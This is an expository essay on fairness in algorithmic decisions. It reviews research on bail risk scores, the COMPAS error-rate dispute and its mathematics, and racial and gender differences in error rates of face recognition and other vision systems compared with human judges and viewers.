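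Field evidence is limited, and some of it is less favourable to algorithms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that uses a defendant's age and criminal history. They randomised whether the judge saw the score in each of nearly 1,900 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to require cash bail. Following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges' own. This doesn't refute the New York study, because the points system is much cruder than Kleinberg's classifier and the trial covered only one county. But it does mean that a finding that an algorithm outperforms judges can't be assumed to hold for other algorithms or other judges.

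### Racial bias in judges' decisions

Comparing how many Black and white defendants judges release isn't enough to show whether the judges are biased, since the two groups may differ in risk. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, a 2017 working paper by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, looks at borderline cases in Miami and Philadelphia. A judge who applies one standard to everybody will stop releasing people at the same level of risk whatever their race, so her borderline white and Black defendants should get into trouble about as often after release. If the white defendants get into trouble more often, she has been accepting a higher level of risk for them.

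Arnold and colleagues focused on borderline cases, using the fact that chance determines whether a defendant gets a lenient or a strict judge. The defendants released only because they got a lenient judge are roughly the borderline cases. Comparing everyone a judge released would not work, because if most white defendants are very safe, their average will look good even when the judge applies a looser standard to the risky ones.

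Release raised the chance of a new arrest before the end of the case by 24.6 percentage points for borderline white defendants and by 4.9 points for borderline Black defendants, though the latter increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap of 19.8 points (after rounding) suggests a considerable bias against Black defendants. Simply comparing averages would have suggested, if anything, a bias against white defendants.

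Arnold and colleagues think the bias against Black defendants is more likely to come from inaccurate stereotypes than from hostility. Inexperienced part-time judges showed more bias than experienced ones, and the study found no sign of bias against Hispanic defendants. Black and white judges showed similar levels of bias, but those estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence. If the explanation is right, better predictions could reduce the bias even if judges' attitudes didn't change.

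The economists Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy have pointed out that the borderline Black and white defendants compared in the test may differ in ways other than race, such as the charges against them. If judges tolerate more risk for some charges than for others, outcomes for the two groups can differ even though no judge treats defendants who differ only in race differently. The 19.8 points are therefore good evidence of bias but not a precise measurement of it.

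### The same yardstick for judge and algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used a different measure, which also works for algorithms. They compared the release rates of white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The measure includes any unequal treatment of equally risky people, whether it comes from hostility, stereotypes or accurate generalisations about a group.

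The measure requires an estimate of how many defendants of each race would misbehave if judges released them all. No judge releases everyone, but some come close, so Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against the judge's release rate, and extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In New York, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved alike, and 87% of judges contributed to such a gap.

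The same three economists had already applied this method to an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021). They trained a classifier much like Kleinberg's on the same city's cases, without giving it race, ethnicity or sex, and set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants, and the gap was still 7.9 points between defendants who would have behaved alike. A simpler formula, modelled on a tool already in wide use, left a gap of 6.7 points.

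The race-blind classifier therefore seems to have treated the races less equally than the judges it might replace. The comparison is not quite fair, since 4.2 is a deliberately low estimate for the judges and nobody had tried to reduce the classifier's gap. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a classifier will treat the races equally if it isn't given race.

By the published estimates, the classifier would have released about 65% of the white defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again (0.226 ÷ 0.346), compared with about 49% of such Black defendants (0.213 ÷ 0.436). This difference accounts for most of the 7.9 points. Among defendants who would have done neither, the racial difference was small enough to be due to chance. The classifier's inequality therefore came mainly from releasing more of the white defendants who would have missed court or been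 rearrested, and less, if at all, from unnecessarily detaining Black defendants who would not have.

Those two sums divide by the base rates. An estimated 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have misbehaved. Arnold and colleagues stress that this difference needn't be innate and could come from discrimination, for example if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. But as long as the difference is in the records, a classifier that predicts those records well will tend to give Black defendants higher scores, including many who would not have misbehaved.

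### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the results. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted everyone above 4 as "higher risk". For Black and white defendants, its tables give these figures:

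| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positives: rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Misses: rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge doesn't know who will reoffend and needs to know how likely someone with a given score is to do so. By this measure (the bottom row of the table), Black and white defendants with a higher-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica's own analysis also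 found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants by risk equally well within each race, getting a little over 62% of pairs right.

ProPublica's figures contain an error, though it doesn't settle the dispute. ProPublica removed people it could not follow for two years, but kept some who had already reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also affects the bottom row of the table, but makes little difference to the rates of false positives and misses.

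### Why the measures conflict

Both sides could be right about the numbers because the two measures can't usually be equal at once. The proof needs only four quantities, each of them a share within one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the system flags as high risk. It equals one minus the miss rate.
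- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the system flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the system correctly flags p × TPR × N of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and the number of wrong flags is p × TPR × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

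FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Now suppose that a score works equally well for two groups in the sense that PPV and TPR are both 0.6. The last two factors are then (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.4 in each group. If half of one group reoffend, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 40%. If 30% of the other group reoffend, p/(1 − p) is 3/7 and the false positive rate is about 17%. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

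| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffend, not flagged (misses) | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged (false positives) | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 300 | 580 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

Equalizing the false positive rates would make another measure unequal, such as the share of reoffenders the system catches. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% while a flag still means a 60% chance of reoffending, the system would have to catch only about 26% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in the other group.

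*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. In both versions, the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It also shrinks as predictions improve. If PPV and TPR were both 0.9, the same two groups would have false positive rates of 10% and about 4%, so the gap would be 6 points instead of 23. People who care mainly about equality therefore also have a reason to want more accurate classifiers.

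As Johnson pointed out, conflicts between fairness measures affect human decisions too. A bail judge who jails some defendants and releases others produces correct detentions, unnecessary detentions and mistaken releases, and the same equation connects them. If base rates differ between groups and her predictions are imperfect, she can't equalise all three measures across the groups, however fair-minded she is. Unlike with a machine, nobody can work out her error rates, because a jailed defendant never gets the chance to show that the detention was unnecessary. People may therefore overlook a conflict in a judge's decisions that they would notice in a machine's results.

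### Lay people and COMPAS on the same defendants

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online, most of whom had no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants whose later records were available, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. On average, participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A majority vote among the people who judged the same defendant was right 67% of the time.

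The errors of these majority votes look very much like those of COMPAS:

| | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Misses, Black | Misses, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who did not see the defendant's race | 37% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| People who saw the defendant's race | 40% | 26% | 30% | 42% |
| COMPAS | 40% | 25% | 31% | 48% |

People who did not know defendants' race still wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They knew each defendant's age and number of previous convictions, which differ on average between the groups. Racial hostility towards individual defendants is an unlikely explanation, because they couldn't see anyone's race. COMPAS had a somewhat larger gap in false positives, in the same direction.

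Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which they described as having 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) called this description false, saying that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction seems fair, but it doesn't make COMPAS any more accurate than the short formula.

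A better objection is that participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which bail judges seldom do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the difference was especially large when participants got no feedback. The algorithms also did better when the files contained more information. Since judges work with long files and little feedback, the original tie probably overstates how well human judgement compares with algorithms.

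### Which measure fairness requires

If no decision-maker can satisfy every measure, we need to know which of them, if any, fairness requires. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman partly sides with ProPublica in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, but fairness concerns how we treat people, so we need to look at the errors and the harm they cause. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to misses within each group. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, and a court that accepted fewer wrongful acquittals for defendants of one race would be valuing their liberty less.

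Black defendants in Broward County had 805 false positives and 532 misses, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. White defendants had 349 and 461, or about 0.8 to 1. Hellman treats such a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof. Her measure is also less strict than ProPublica's. In the worked example above, the ratio is 1 to 1 in both groups, even though the false positive rates are 40% and 17%.

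The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to doubt its importance is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had also arrested about 1,640 harmless Black residents, all of whom got low scores. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 23%, the same as for white defendants. The 805 people wrongly rated higher-risk would have been no better off, and 1,640 others would have been arrested needlessly. Because needless arrests can make the rates equal, their equality can't be a very direct measure of fairness.

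Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) generalises the attack with a thought experiment about coins. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and people are sorted into two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. This seems fair to everyone. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land as often as their labels imply, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails. The predictor wrongly predicts heads for 3 of the 10 tails in room A (30%) and 4 of the 10 in room B (40%). Its predictions of heads are correct 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B.

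So even with equal base rates, a predictor that seems perfectly fair fails both ProPublica's measure and the version of Northpointe's that covers everyone above a cut-off. Of the measures Hedden examines, only calibration within groups remains a possible requirement of fairness. It requires that among people with the same score, the same share of each group turn out positive. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness. A bank that scored applicants only by district and ignored their incomes might be well calibrated, yet treat the creditworthy residents of poor districts badly.

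The coin example is convincing against the view that unequal error rates always amount to unfairness, but it is less clear what it shows about courts. In *People Are Not Coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object that each coin has its own true chance of landing heads, whereas a risk score judges a defendant by what similar people have done. Someone chose which similarities count, and the scores may be less informative for one group than for another. Hedden can reply that those choices would make the system unfair, and that the unequal error rates are at most a sign of it. If so, his view is closer to Hellman's than it first appears, since she also treats unequal error rates as a reason to investigate.

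Hellman's emphasis on treatment implies that how much unequal error rates matter depends on what happens to people with high scores, which the rates alone may not show. A false positive is serious when a high score leads to weeks in jail, but hardly anyone would have reason to complain about the same unequal error rates if a high score led to a text message about the court date and a free bus ticket.

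## Uneven errors in face recognition and other vision systems

Bail scores have unequal error rates partly because recorded reoffending differs between groups. Face matching is simpler in this respect, because each comparison has a correct answer. If a face matcher confuses strangers more often in one group than in another, the cause must be the software, the photographs or the way people use them.

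A vision system can be less accurate for some groups without anyone being prejudiced against them. If a shop's camera wrongly identifies someone as a thief, the lack of intent does little to reduce the harm to that person.

### Gender Shades

The best-known early evidence concerns a different task. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that labelled a photograph of a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and graded each person's skin on a six-point medical scale. The programs' error rates were:

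| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the time overall, but it failed for one darker-skinned woman in five, which the overall figure doesn't show. An error rate near 35% is very poor, since tossing a coin would be wrong half the time. Skin colour alone can't explain the results, because Face++ made almost no errors on darker-skinned men.

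The companies could fix many of these errors. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes this improvement to more balanced training data. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, misclassified 31% of these women. In 2022 Microsoft stopped offering gender classification to new customers.

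Gender Shades tested gender classifiers, which don't recognise individuals, but people often cite it as proof that face recognition is biased. A gender classifier takes one photograph and picks from a fixed list of categories, while a face matcher converts two photographs into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. The matcher has no category for any particular person, and it usually compares people who were not in its training data. A company can therefore do well at one task and badly at the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people confuse the two tasks and tested whether matching had a similar problem.

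### The NIST test of 2019

Grother and his co-authors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 mostly commercial programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the rest, the team used country of birth as a proxy and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

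False positives, where the program matches two different people, were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in one group as in another. Misses usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as common for women as for men, and more common for children and old people than for the middle-aged. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rate.

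The two kinds of error affect different people. When it released the results, NIST explained that a false negative may only mean someone has to try again to unlock their phone, while a false positive in a database search puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny.

In the mugshots, Black people had more false positives than white people but the lowest miss rate of any group. The programs declared matches too readily for Black faces, which produces more false positives and fewer misses, so it is slightly misleading to say that they worked worse on those faces.

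### How the errors become uneven

Some of the causes arise when the photograph is taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running summary of its tests, explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin and too much light can overexpose fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. Each of these problems removes detail, so two pictures of the same person look less alike and the system misses more matches. The 2019 results fit this explanation. The police had taken the mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for all races. The border photographs were of lower quality, and the systems generally missed more matches in them for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

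False positives are uneven even in excellent photographs, so bad photography can't be the whole explanation. The training images probably matter more for these errors. The Federation of American Scientists gives the hypothetical example of a training set with only one Black person. The program could tell that person from everyone else by skin colour alone, without learning which features distinguish Black people from one another.

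Real training sets are less extreme but have often been lopsided. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early collection drawn from news photographs, 77.5% of the images showed men. In NIST's 2019 test, several programs from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. In Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*, NIST's Craig Watson called it an assumption that these developers had trained on more Asian faces, because NIST doesn't know what data any company used.

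Including equal numbers of people from each group in the training data isn't enough to even out the errors. The training set BUPT-Balancedface was balanced across four racial groups, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture than the others. The Federation of American Scientists also cites experiments in which balanced data still gave unequal results, so training data are probably only part of the cause.

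Whatever the cause, some groups' faces lie closer together in the program's internal representation. Two strangers from such a group typically get a higher similarity score than two strangers from another group. Nearly all systems apply the same cut-off to everybody, so a modest difference in typical scores becomes a large difference in error rates.

A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that strangers' similarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the average is 0 in group A and 1 in group B. The chance that two strangers from the same group score above the cut-off is then:

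| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 741 | 43 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 31,600 | 110 |

The two bell curves overlap a great deal, and most pairs of strangers in group B get similarity scores no higher than those of many pairs in group A. But a cut-off for face matching sits far out in the tail, where a small shift in the curve multiplies the number of errors. A stricter cut-off makes false positives rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between the two groups' rates. Ratios like NIST's are therefore hard to interpret without the underlying error rates.

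Some researchers set the cut-off to give a chosen false positive rate and then report only misses. Grother and colleagues criticise this practice because it hides differences in false positives between groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that the international standard for such tests now recommends a single cut-off for all groups.

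Searching a database multiplies the errors again. If f is the chance that two strangers match, the chance of at least one false match among N strangers is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly N × f when that product is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, works through a database of 100,000 people. Suppose 20,000 of them belong to group B, where f is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 to group A, where f is 1 in 10 million, and that nobody matches across groups. If an operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, the expected number of false matches is:

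group B: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200

group A: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8

Group B gets 25 times as many false matches although it makes up only a fifth of the database. If it made up half, as it might in a police collection, it would get 100 times as many.

Developers can partly correct for the shift without knowing anyone's race. One method compares the new photograph with several hundred other faces, takes the 100 highest scores, and calculates their average m and standard deviation d. It replaces each raw score s with (s − m)/d. A photograph that resembles many people has a high m, so it needs a higher raw score to count as a match. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) found that, in simulated video, this method reduced the ratio of the highest group's false positive rate to the lowest group's from 33 to 12, and also reduced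 misses.

### The figures in 2025 and 2026

Face matching has become much more accurate since 2019. The Federation of American Scientists reports that by March 2026 the best program missed about one in 500 genuine matches between mugshots when its cut-off was set to allow one false match in a million.

The gaps between groups remain large. In NIST's figures from March 2025, the top program's false positive rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65, a 358-fold difference. Across the ten best programs, the rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. These rates are for comparisons between strangers of the same sex, age group and region, who are harder to tell apart than strangers picked at random.

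The 358 should not be taken too literally, because it is the ratio between the two most extreme of many small groups, and a few wrongly labelled visa photographs could inflate it. Cameras and lighting also differ between countries. The chief scientist of one large face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that in practice the company finds racial differences of a factor of about 1.5. The company has an interest in the differences looking small, but NIST's good-quality portraits don't show how large they are in any particular customer's system either.

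There is also no steady trend towards equal error rates. Among companies that submitted several versions to NIST, some reduced both the absolute and the relative gaps within two or three years. Others reduced only the absolute gap, and for some the relative gap grew.

The French company Idemia is one of the firms that claim to have largely solved the problem. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the company's 2022 announcement that its false match rates were nearly identical across groups. The best independent check is *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, carried out for the Home Office.

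The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 police custody photographs, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. The lowest score for a correct match was 3981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3051, so any cut-off between these scores gave no errors for any group.

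Groups differed when the laboratory moved the cut-off outside this range. At a cut-off of 2010, 5% of searches for people not in the database produced a false match. The rate was 9.1% for Black women, 3.6% for Black men and 3.2% for white women, though these differences fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Black women made up 29% of the people wrongly returned as the best match and white men 8%, even though each of the six combinations of ethnicity and sex had the same number of searches. At a very strict cut-off of 7727, the system missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

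This impressive result shows that a program can have equal error rates because it makes no errors. But the test included only 60 Black women. Even if 5% of Black women were prone to false matches, a sample of 60 would contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The laboratory also excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of genuine matches. Above all, the photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a still from a shop camera is usually much worse.

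### Small gaps, poor photographs and old software

The industry replies to figures like NIST's that ratios exaggerate the problem. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association (2020), an American trade body, pointed to false match rates below 1% despite the size of the gaps. It added that NIST could detect no difference in false positives in the most accurate search programs, and that this would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology.

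Both points have some merit. It doesn't matter much if a program errs once in a billion comparisons for one group and twice in a billion for another. Grother and colleagues also name six developers, including Idemia, whose search programs had roughly equal false positive rates across groups. Uneven errors are therefore avoidable, at least with good photographs.

However, "below 1%" is reassuring only for a single comparison, such as unlocking a phone. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a search through a million strangers would produce about 100 false matches. The 2025 rate for older West African women, about 1 in 50, is also above 1%.

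Poor photographs weaken the reply further. NIST's 2019 test included no surveillance video, because there are almost no large collections of such images with known identities. Geradts, a forensic scientist in the Netherlands, tried to get around this by generating passport photographs, degraded security-camera stills and simulated video of 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups. He tested eight programs, including one that forensic laboratories use.

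The groups hardly differed on the passport photographs. On the stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false positive rate, while European faces had almost no false positives. Newer programs were more accurate but not fairer. The program with the best overall results on the stills had the widest gap between groups on video.

Artificial faces are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The image generator made faces in some groups too similar, and Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. A second generator produced gaps about half as large. But the effect had the same direction in two collections of real photographs, where white faces had less than a fifth of the average false positive rate. One collection consisted of good-quality photographs,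 so the reassuring passport result may not hold for real people.

Low resolution can cause false matches by itself. In a 2026 presentation, Grother shows a face only 32 pixels wide that scores high against a photograph of someone else, and he advises operators to keep such images out of these systems. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) found that compressing photographs to about a kilobyte widened the absolute gaps in accuracy between groups, severely in the JPEG 2000 format and only slightly in some others. The gaps in false matches barely changed, so the wider accuracy gaps came mainly from missed matches.

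Old software is the other weak point, because findings about the best programs of 2026 don't apply to a customer who bought a program in 2014. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, which programs from 2024 and 2025 match easily but two from 2014 fail to match. The National Physical Laboratory tested an older Cognitec program in Britain's national police database and found that the program's errors were uneven at a low cut-off.

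Face recognition systems have to find a face before they can compare it with others, and some of the oldest software handles this first step. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* describes a 2025 study of three face detectors from free software packages that many programmers learn from. The researchers, some of whom worked with the US Department of Homeland Security, photographed volunteers in a realistic trial. Detection failed for 0.28% of people with the lightest skin and 24.34% of those with the darkest. Skin tone predicted failure better than self-reported race did, which suggests that the problem was how the detectors processed light and dark areas of an image.

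The gap did not appear when the researchers tested the software on a more carefully selected set of photographs, so a developer who had used only those would have missed it. Testers can also leave detection failures out of a matcher's error rates if they count only the faces that the system found. In Geradts's study, one detector found no face in 14.9% of the images, and adding a second one reduced this to 3.4%.

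### Animal labels and bars of soap

Uneven errors also occur outside face recognition. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 *Wired* found that the app did not identify gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys in photographs of them, and in 2023 the *New York Times* found that it still couldn't identify most primates.

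This could happen without anyone at Google intending the insult. An image labeller chooses from thousands of categories, and a standard training program penalises every wrong choice equally, so "gorilla" for a person counts the same as "spaniel" for a terrier. Unless the developers decide that some errors are worse than others, nothing in this training makes the system more likely to avoid them. Google made such a decision when it removed the label, accepting that the app would miss every real gorilla in order to avoid labelling people as gorillas.

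Newer models don't need a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images with captions and can compare a picture with any phrase. OpenAI tested it on portraits using labels that included "animal" and several apes. CLIP gave about 5% of the portraits a non-human label, with a rate of about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other racial group.

Training on more data has reduced this error but has not consistently reduced others. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane and colleagues compared models of the same type trained on 400 million and 2 billion images. The models trained on more images were less likely to label a person as an ape. But as the training data grew, the larger models became more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals, by 65% and 69% respectively, while the smaller models became less likely to do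 so. Many current systems that describe photographs in free text contain a network trained in a similar way, and their developers can't solve the problem by deleting a word from a list.

Vision systems also make uneven errors on photographs of objects. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries et al., 2019) tested commercial labelling services on photographs of household objects from around the world. The services were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on objects from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. They could recognise a soap dispenser in a British bathroom, but labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food. Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models in 2023 and found that the accuracy gap between world regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. The newer models had improved everywhere,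 but most on photographs from places where earlier models already did well.

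## How people perform on the same visual tasks

Tests of face-matching programs show how uneven their errors are, but not whether people would do better. A program with uneven errors can still be an improvement if it replaces border officers or shop guards whose errors are more uneven. To compare the two, researchers have to give people and programs the same pictures.

### The other-race effect

People recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races. Psychologists have studied this other-race effect for more than 50 years. But if white viewers do worse with East Asian faces than with white ones, the East Asian photographs may simply have been harder. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines the effect as an interaction between the viewer's race and the race of the face, so measuring it requires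 both groups of viewers and both sets of faces.

Accuracy is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a pair of photographs of one person gets a higher similarity rating than a pair of two different people, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. Suppose white viewers score 0.90 on white faces and 0.80 on East Asian faces, while East Asian viewers score 0.86 and 0.84. Both groups do better with the white faces, so those photographs are probably easier. But the advantage is 0.10 for white viewers and only 0.02 for East Asian viewers, and the difference between these, 0.08, is the other-race effect.

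The main cause seems to be experience. Between about three and nine months of age, infants get better at telling faces of their own race apart and worse at telling other faces apart. Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, recorded the brain activity of East Asian and white participants and found that other-race faces lay closer together in the brain's representation of faces. Face-matching software confuses strangers for much the same reason. Researchers can control which faces they use to train a neural network, which they can't do with a child. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* varied those training faces and reached the conclusion in its title. So people, like vision systems, can be worse at recognising one group without any hostility towards it.

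### Two early comparisons

Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested whether the effect also depends on where a program was made. They averaged the scores of eight programs from Western countries into one "Western" algorithm, and those of five programs from China, Japan and Korea into an "East Asian" one. Each algorithm did better with faces from its own part of the world when tested on about 3.6 million pairs of photographs, with the strict cut-offs that security applications need.

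The researchers then gave 80 pairs of faces to both algorithms and to 26 students in Texas, who saw each pair for two seconds. The students showed the usual other-race effect. Both algorithms did better with white faces, the Western one by a far larger margin, and their accuracy depended more on the race of the face than the students' did. This is evidence that the algorithms of the time were less neutral than people, but it is not very strong, since only ten of the students were East Asian. The algorithms came from a 2006 competition and predate the deep neural networks that face-matching software uses now.

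Ten years later the machines were much more accurate. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (Dooley, Downing and colleagues, 2021) tested 545 lay people, six neural networks that the researchers had trained, and three commercial systems on the same questions. One task was to find a person among nine photographs of people of the same sex and skin type. People were right 68.3% of the time and the six networks 92.5%. The other task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. People were right 78.9% of the time and the six networks 94.1%.

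People did somewhat better with faces of their own skin type. But every group of participants, including women, did better with men's faces than with women's, so familiarity with one's own group can't be the whole explanation. The networks had more trouble with women's faces too. Dooley and colleagues concluded that people and machines were biased to a similar degree. The results for finding a face among nine show how much this depends on the measure:

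| | People | Six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, darker-skinned women | 55.5% | 89.9% |
| Right answers, lighter-skinned men | 78.3% | 94.7% |
| Gap in accuracy | 22.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Women's error rate divided by men's | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Darker-skinned women have about twice the error rate of lighter-skinned men in both columns, but the gap in percentage points is almost five times as large for people as for AI. The gap in points seems more important for someone choosing between people and AI, because it shows how many more mistakes darker-skinned women would suffer.

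The claim of similar bias also relies on overlapping margins of error, which are weak evidence for it. When people judged pairs, their odds of answering correctly were 1.39 times as high for men's faces as for women's. The 95% confidence interval for the networks' ratio ran from 1.02 to 1.61, so their bias could have been close to zero or larger than people's. Two of the commercial systems made too few errors to test for bias.

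### Very hard faces and trained examiners

If good systems rarely err on ordinary photographs, researchers need harder ones. Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, used an open-source program to search a large collection for similar-looking photographs of different people and dissimilar-looking photographs of the same person. They showed 83 pairs to 105 people, 54 of them Black and 51 white, and kept the 20 pairs that people found hardest. On these, people's median AUC was between 0.60 and 0.67 for each combination of viewer's race and face's race. Two leading commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, scored a perfect 1.0.

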